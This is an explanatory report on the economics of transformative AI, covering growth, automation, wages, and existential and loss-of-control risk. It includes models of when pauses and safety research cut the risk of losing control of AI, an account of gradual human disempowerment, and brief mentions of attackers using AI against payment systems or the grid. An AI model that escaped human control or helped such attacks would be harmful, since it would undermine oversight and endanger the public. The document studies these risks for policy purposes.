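A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. The variable x is the fraction of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on it or by banning profitable but risky technologies. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the risk and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

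Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and technology then doubles.

| What society does | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consumes the same fraction as before | +100 percent | 0.20 percent |
| Follows the model's best long-run policy | +32 percent | 0.087 percent |
| Keeps consumption unchanged | No change | 0.05 percent |

The middle row is this reference's calculation from the model's long-run growth rates, with a curvature of 1.5. Society consumes part of the gain and uses the rest for safety. In the full simulation, risk rises at first, because people are too poor to give up consumption for safety, and falls later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if curvature is above 1, so that extra consumption loses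 value quickly enough as people get richer.

In the simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely from today. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small because the simulation assumes a risk today of 0.1 percent a year, a figure from a 2007 report that predates modern AI.

There is some evidence that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But people buy health care mainly for themselves, whereas protection from extinction benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it.

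Rivalry between countries could also keep the risk high. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 draft linked risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself. The current hazard function includes technology directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe resolves his criticism. The model still doesn't account for rivalry, because in it a single planner sets policy for everyone.

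The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to other technology:

yearly risk = technology ÷ (1 + years elapsed)²

Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than 1 + years elapsed, because the total risk is then limited, but faster growth makes catastrophe certain. AI could lead to the second case if it sped up dangerous research while laws, institutions and safety methods improved only as fast as before.

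### Slower adoption and time to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a separate reason for caution. In their model, society learns only over time how much harm a new technology will do, and the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

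A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI would add $10 billion to an industry's output this year. If the industry adopts AI now, there is a 10 percent chance that it will later suffer irreversible damage worth ten times what AI is then adding each year. Waiting a year would reveal whether the danger is real. If AI still adds $10 billion a year when the damage occurs, waiting costs $10 billion and avoids an expected loss of $10 billion. If AI adds $30 billion a year by then, waiting still costs $10 billion but avoids an expected loss of $30 billion.

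Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with productivity because more capable AI would do more harm if someone misused it or lost control of it. In their model, firms adopt AI too quickly because they ignore part of the harm. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. Rules that apply equally to all industries help but generally don't fully solve the problem. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the policy that could work best is a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

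This is compatible with the result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who study how fast technology advances rather than how fast firms adopt it. Their planner lowers x in part by restricting risky technologies after they are invented, so society could invent quickly and adopt slowly. But invention and adoption are hard to separate when AI does research, because a company that uses its newest model in its own laboratory also speeds up the development of the next one.

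### Should a new model wait before it helps build the next?

Dario Amodei has proposed a limit on this use. In September 2026, he called for slower gains in AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic will itself wait 14 days, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

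Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how much such delays could help. In the model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The monthly risk of losing control of AI is:

monthly risk = (risk from running the current model + risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

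A pause removes the risk from new progress, but the current model remains dangerous. Going slowly without doing more safety research adds months of exposure to that danger without reducing it. Delay lowers the total risk only if safety research is productive enough during that time, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

Gan's scenario takes its numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering. If development continues at full speed, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In the scenario, the risk of catastrophe during that period is 75 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper with a similar model, estimates that a year of safety research at the usual level would cut all later risk by about 64 percent.

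Halting capabilities work for 60 to 90 days at the start of the period would lower the risk from 75 percent to between 66 and 69 percent, according to this report's calculation from these values. If the laboratory also moved the idle computing power to safety research, the risk would fall to between 55 and 62 percent. A 14-day halt without extra safety research would lower the risk only to 74 percent. These figures leave out the danger from existing models during the halt. They also overstate the effect of a single wait of the kind Amodei proposes, because people and older models could continue capabilities work during it, though the wait would apply again to later models.

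Longer delays could do much more, but they might let a rival catch up. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap risk at about 1 percent a month and to delay no more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

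If safety research is about a fifth more productive than that minimum, the laboratory could keep both promises by working on safety first and capabilities later. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a laboratory that delays capabilities work by a year needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to progress as fast as it would have without the delay, and can use the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two, so the loss in economic output is large at first but temporary.

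Critics of Amodei's proposal want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an early pause in AI research followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Gan's model can't be used to resolve this dispute because it represents the rival as a fixed deadline and omits how China would respond.

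### Weak links as targets

The form AI takes could matter as well as its speed. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner. The task model supports part of this argument. This reference's calculation shows how total output changes when only the payments system changes, assuming that system accounts for 5 percent of spending and the elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5.

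| Change in the payments system | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely productive | +5 percent |
| It loses 90 percent of its capacity | −31 percent |
| It loses 99 percent of its capacity | −83 percent |

Disabling one essential task can stop much of the economy, even though improving that task adds little. In the podcast episode *Our AI future from abundance to apocalypse*, Jones also names the electric grid as a possible target.

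The asymmetry is a formal property of the model, but Jones argues only informally that someone could use AI to cause such damage. A failed payments system is also very different from extinction, because engineers can repair it. A pathogen from a hacked virology laboratory would be harder to contain.

In these examples, AI makes a human attacker more capable, which is closer to augmentation than to automation. But automation could make the damage worse. If software runs the grid and no one remembers how to run it by hand, an attack that disables the software could cause a longer outage.

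### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) link catastrophe more directly to replacing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power, because institutions would stop needing people. Their argument is informal and has six premises.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, though not automatically. For example, people can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and most customers can afford it because they work too. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the same institutions have also produced slavery-like exploitation and political murder.

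The argument continues that institutions keep serving people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on their labour and thinking. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence especially important and easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes without working, but they live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so they are weak evidence of how people would fare in a society that needs no workers.

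Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that people would lose influence if AI did their work. A strike achieves little when AI can replace the strikers, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Growth models support this premise only when automation is nearly complete. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers receive 45 percent of income in 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers eventually receive all income if a few essential tasks always need them. Such weak links may therefore protect people's bargaining power while they last. People could also keep their spending power under full automation if they owned enough of the machines, but income alone would not give them control over decisions they had handed to AI.

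Another premise of the argument is that institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, which AI would carry out more effectively. Acemoglu and Lensman give this premise some formal support by showing that firms adopt AI too quickly when they ignore part of the damage. But regulators can use AI too, for example to find violations they would otherwise miss, so better AI need not favour the firms.

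Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of influence would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend their wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more people. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out protest, political conflict and people's ability to see where events are leading and change course. This is a strong objection to the idea of a slow decline without serious opposition, but it is not fully reassuring, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden and severe social conflict.

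The final premise is that people would end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe. In the milder version, people stay rich but the economy increasingly serves purposes they did not choose. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Trammell and Korinek show formally that wages can fall towards zero when machines are perfect substitutes for people and resources are scarce, which fits the harsher version. However, people who own land or machines could remain rich even if wages fell that far. The milder version would count as an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control were permanent.

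### Would augmentation be safer?

One clear safety advantage of keeping people in their jobs is that someone may notice a mistake or refuse a harmful order. Removing the lawyer's ten-minute check, for example, would raise output but also remove a chance to catch an error. Such checks protect less when AI produces more than people can read, as it does at Anthropic.

Augmentation does not prevent misuse or dangerous research. A terrorist with an AI assistant is an augmented worker in the economic sense, as is a scientist who uses AI to develop a more dangerous pathogen. For these risks, the person's goal matters more than whether a human or an AI performs the task.

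Automation can also make safety work cheaper. Amodei argues that AI could be among the best defenses against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Lifland doubts that AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI will solve the problem within a year or two.

In Gan's model, AI's effect on risk depends on which research it speeds up. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, the laboratory would reach each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as before, but would spend half as long there. The risk from running models would halve, while the risk from new progress would stay the same. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses a similar model, attributes half of the total risk to running models. With that split, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 65 percent, by this report's calculation.

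If AI doubled only the speed of capability research, the final model would arrive after 9 months instead of 18, and the laboratory would have half as much safety knowledge by then. Each month of running the model would be about 2.2 times as dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory normally uses half of its computing power for capability research and only 5 percent for safety, so AI that automates research could easily speed up capability research more than safety research. Policies that favour augmentation would reduce this risk only if they slowed capability research more than safety research.

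## Can AI be steered toward helping workers, and would that cost growth?

Several economists argue that markets produce too much automation and too little technology that gives people valuable new work. They accept that automation often makes an economy richer, but they argue that firms and AI developers choose between the two kinds of technology based on their own profits, which leave out part of the effect on everyone else. If these economists are right, better policy could raise wages with little loss of output, or even raise both.

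### Why markets might automate too much

The argument assumes that innovation can favor either automation or new tasks for workers. An engineer who spends a year building software to replace lawyers can't spend that year building tools for new legal services. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the balance between automation and new tasks has shifted in recent decades, but this doesn't show that a government could shift it on purpose.

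The argument also requires firms to face the wrong prices. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that US taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of labour income, but only about 10 percent of income from equipment and software in the 2010s and 5 percent after a 2017 reform.

Suppose a lawyer charges $120 for a contract review, pays $36 of it in tax and would not do the work for less than the remaining $84. A machine does the review for $110, including $4 in tax. The firm saves $10, but the government loses $32 in tax. If the lawyer then stops working, the economy has used $106 worth of machinery to save $84 worth of the lawyer's time. If the lawyer instead moves straight to another job worth $120, the economy gains. The tax argument therefore depends on automation reducing employment.

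Wages can distort the choice too. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that managers have a reason to replace workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays $50 an hour to someone who would earn $35 in their next-best job and produce $35 of output there. Replacing them with a machine that costs $45 an hour saves the firm $5 but leaves the economy $10 worse off, because the machine costs $10 more than the worker produces in the other job.

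Firms may also ignore some of the gains from augmentation. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, estimates that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and reorganisation for every dollar on machine learning. Workers can take those skills to a competitor, so the firm that paid for the training gets only part of the benefit. Job losses can also harm whole communities at no cost to the firm.

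Each premise is plausible, but nobody has measured how much these factors shift AI development towards automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence of where AI investment goes.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that AI researchers have treated imitating people as a goal ever since, partly because they know a task is possible if people already do it. Managers like such systems because they can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the business.

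The trap concerns bargaining power. Workers with essential knowledge can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions because their employer can't own what they know. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own and copy it. People who are no longer essential then depend on whoever controls the technology, and have little power to change that.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation does. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. This is a better argument for invention than against automation, because machines that take over old tasks also free people to develop new products.

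How economists interpret the historical evidence depends on how they classify machines. Brynjolfsson counts a bulldozer as augmentation because it makes its driver more valuable, and he notes that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820. In a task model, the bulldozer automates digging and leaves the steering to a person. Jones and Tonetti can therefore attribute most past productivity growth to automation without disputing the rise in wages.

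### Which AI is good for workers?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first lets an untrained person service a plane by following instructions, which lowers mechanics' pay. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also helps junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, where there are almost no existing workers to compete with. Only the spacecraft tool is clearly good for all workers, and the economists concede that such tools may be rare.

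They expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement because they think automation needs near-flawless performance, but that requirement is too strong. As the earlier freelance example showed, an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money if the client can recognise bad work.

In a blog reply, Gans objects that the definition is paradoxical. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it lowers its price. Teaching everyone to read likewise lowers the price of literacy, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

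Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, show how automating one person's task can help many others. Their model has two essential tasks, one of which needs a rare skill. In this report's own illustration, one specialist does both tasks and earns up to $100 a day, while two other people lack the skill and earn $60 each elsewhere. AI takes over the specialised task, and all three people do the other one. Each produces $140 of output, after some loss from splitting the job, and the AI costs $56 per person, which leaves up to $84 each. The specialist may lose $16, but the other two gain up to $24 each.

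London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and, together with ride-hailing apps, let millions of people elsewhere drive for a living. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson calculate that American taxi drivers' earnings fell from 67 percent of the average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. Driverless cars could now take over the driving as well.

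Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that the gains could also go to the owners of AI instead of workers. Their argument still shows that favouring augmentation is a poor way to reduce inequality. Computers and the internet gave people new abilities, but mostly raised the pay of those who already earned a lot.

Developers may also be unable to tell whether a general-purpose system will be used to help workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare two tools: a digital assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work, and an Amazon app that directs and dismisses delivery drivers. They suspect that the technology is much the same and only the purpose differs. Separating the two would take a rule about how employers use AI rather than one about AI models. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) goes further, arguing that technology's effects on jobs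 are too unpredictable for governments to steer.

### How much output would steering cost?

Limiting automation gives up some of the extra capital that automation attracts. The table shows this reference's own calculations, in log points relative to an economy without AI. They use the first-order equations of Korinek and colleagues described earlier, and assume that AI does 12 percent of labour's task instances and that there are no new tasks.

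| AI-performed instances that firms automate | Cost saving per instance | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 36 percent | +10.4 | +1.4 |
| 50 percent | 36 percent | +8.6 | +2.4 |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | +7.8 | +1.4 |

If policy shifts a quarter of the instances from automation to augmentation without reducing the savings, output falls by 1.8 points and the average wage rises by 1.0 point. After subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines, the loss of output is about 1 percent. But if firms have to use tools that save 30 percent instead of 36, workers gain nothing and output falls further. Steering therefore helps workers only if augmentation saves nearly as much as the automation it replaces or creates valuable new tasks, an effect the table leaves out.

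### Taxes

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate what different tax changes would do in the United States.

| Change | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tax of 18.2 percent and capital tax of 26.7 percent | +4.0 percent | +0.8 points |
| Automation tax of 10.2 percent, other taxes unchanged | +1.1 percent | +1.9 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9 percent, capital tax cut from 10 to 8.4 percent | +1.6 percent | +2.4 points |

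The best policy in the model, shown in the top row, raises welfare by the equivalent of only 0.38 percent of consumption. An automation tax applies only to machines in tasks where people have a comparative advantage. With a 10.2 percent tax, firms automate such a task only if this cuts its cost by more than 10.2 percent. In the example above, the tax would stop a firm from replacing the $120 lawyer with a $110 machine, but not with a $54 machine. The tax therefore prevents so-so automation but keeps the automation that saves the most.

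A tax on all machinery is cruder than an automation tax because it also raises the price of equipment for tasks that machines should do. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) argues that raising taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. An automation tax avoids taxing the wrong equipment in theory, but a tax office would have to know which tasks people would otherwise do. That is difficult when a firm uses one AI subscription both to help its lawyers and to replace some of them.

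Evidence from factories also weakens the claim that cheap capital replaces workers. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) found that tax breaks for investment led American plants to buy more equipment and hire more people. Employment grew more at plants that also added industrial robots, according to Equitable Growth's *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand*. Lower costs let the plants expand enough to outweigh any replacement of workers. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent, which the researchers link to changes in who the plants hired.

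The study is better evidence about a general machinery tax than about an automation tax, because most factory equipment needs operators and AI agents may not. Some of the new jobs may also have replaced jobs at competing plants. Cutting labour taxes is the safer reform because it encourages hiring without requiring anyone to classify technologies. Brynjolfsson likewise prefers broad incentives, such as a larger tax credit for low earners, because officials can't tell in advance which inventions will augment people.

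### Research funding and public purchasing

Governments could pay for research that firms neglect, such as how to design AI that improves people's decisions. Some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone, and others do worse. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that the US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. They suggest competitive prizes so that officials don't have to pick the winning design.

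Public purchasing may be more powerful. Government insurance pays for 43 percent of American health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. Public insurers could pay for care by nurses who use AI to do work that once required a doctor. After a 2009 law offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records, the share using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent within a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that governments can choose technologies that raise wages.

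Research funding has the advantage of adding options without forbidding any. If a new tool proves less useful than automation, firms can ignore it, and the cost to growth is limited to the money spent.

### Tests of people and AI together

AI developers often measure progress by whether a system beats people at a task. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers developers towards replacing people. They want developers to also report how much better people perform with AI.

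They propose starting with real software problems. Programmers would work alone, with AI in real time, or by handing work to AI and returning to it later. AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure the speed and quality of the work, and whether programmers accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether using it had improved their skills.

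Comparing a human-AI team with AI working alone is essential. If a programmer solves 40 problems out of 100, AI solves 70, and the two together solve 75, the team solves 35 more than the programmer but only five more than AI. A firm would pay for the programmer only if those five extra solutions were worth the wage.

Better tests could show which AI systems work well with people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues cite a 2021 study finding that a more accurate AI system can make a worse teammate, because people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. They suggest early screening with simulated users, since tests with people are slow and expensive, followed by tests with real participants before release. Such tests would cost little compared with restricting automation, but there is no evidence yet that they would change what developers build or what workers earn.

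### Worker voice

Workers often know which tools remove tedious work and which make their expertise less valuable. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including in a 2023 strike. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want unions and other organisations to have more influence over how employers use AI, and suggest updating safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite no study showing that giving workers more influence leads to better AI tools. Established workers may also use that influence to keep others out of their occupations. For example, the American Medical Association has long opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore also recommend looser licensing rules, which some of the workers they want to empower would oppose.

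### Wages, growth and safety

A government that only wants to raise people's incomes could keep the extra output by letting firms automate and then distributing the returns, for example through the kind of public fund described earlier. Brynjolfsson doubts that a promise to share the returns would last, because supporters of free trade also promised to compensate the losers and largely failed to. The case for steering AI instead of redistributing its returns therefore depends more on people's bargaining power than on their wages. Someone who values that power highly might accept slower growth to keep it.

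The goal of growth alone justifies a narrower set of policies, such as correcting taxes and paying for training that firms neglect. It gives no reason to block automation that saves a lot of money.

Safety requires its own rules. A tax on automating office work would do little about AI that speeds up dangerous research, and favouring AI that augments workers would not prevent misuse. Tests of people working with AI are more relevant because they can measure how much AI helps an attacker and whether a human supervisor notices the AI's mistakes.

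Steering may also work only for a limited time. If full automation pushed labour's share of income towards zero, cutting taxes on labour would do little for most people's incomes. Governments could no longer rely on those taxes to pay for redistribution either, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek point out in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*.
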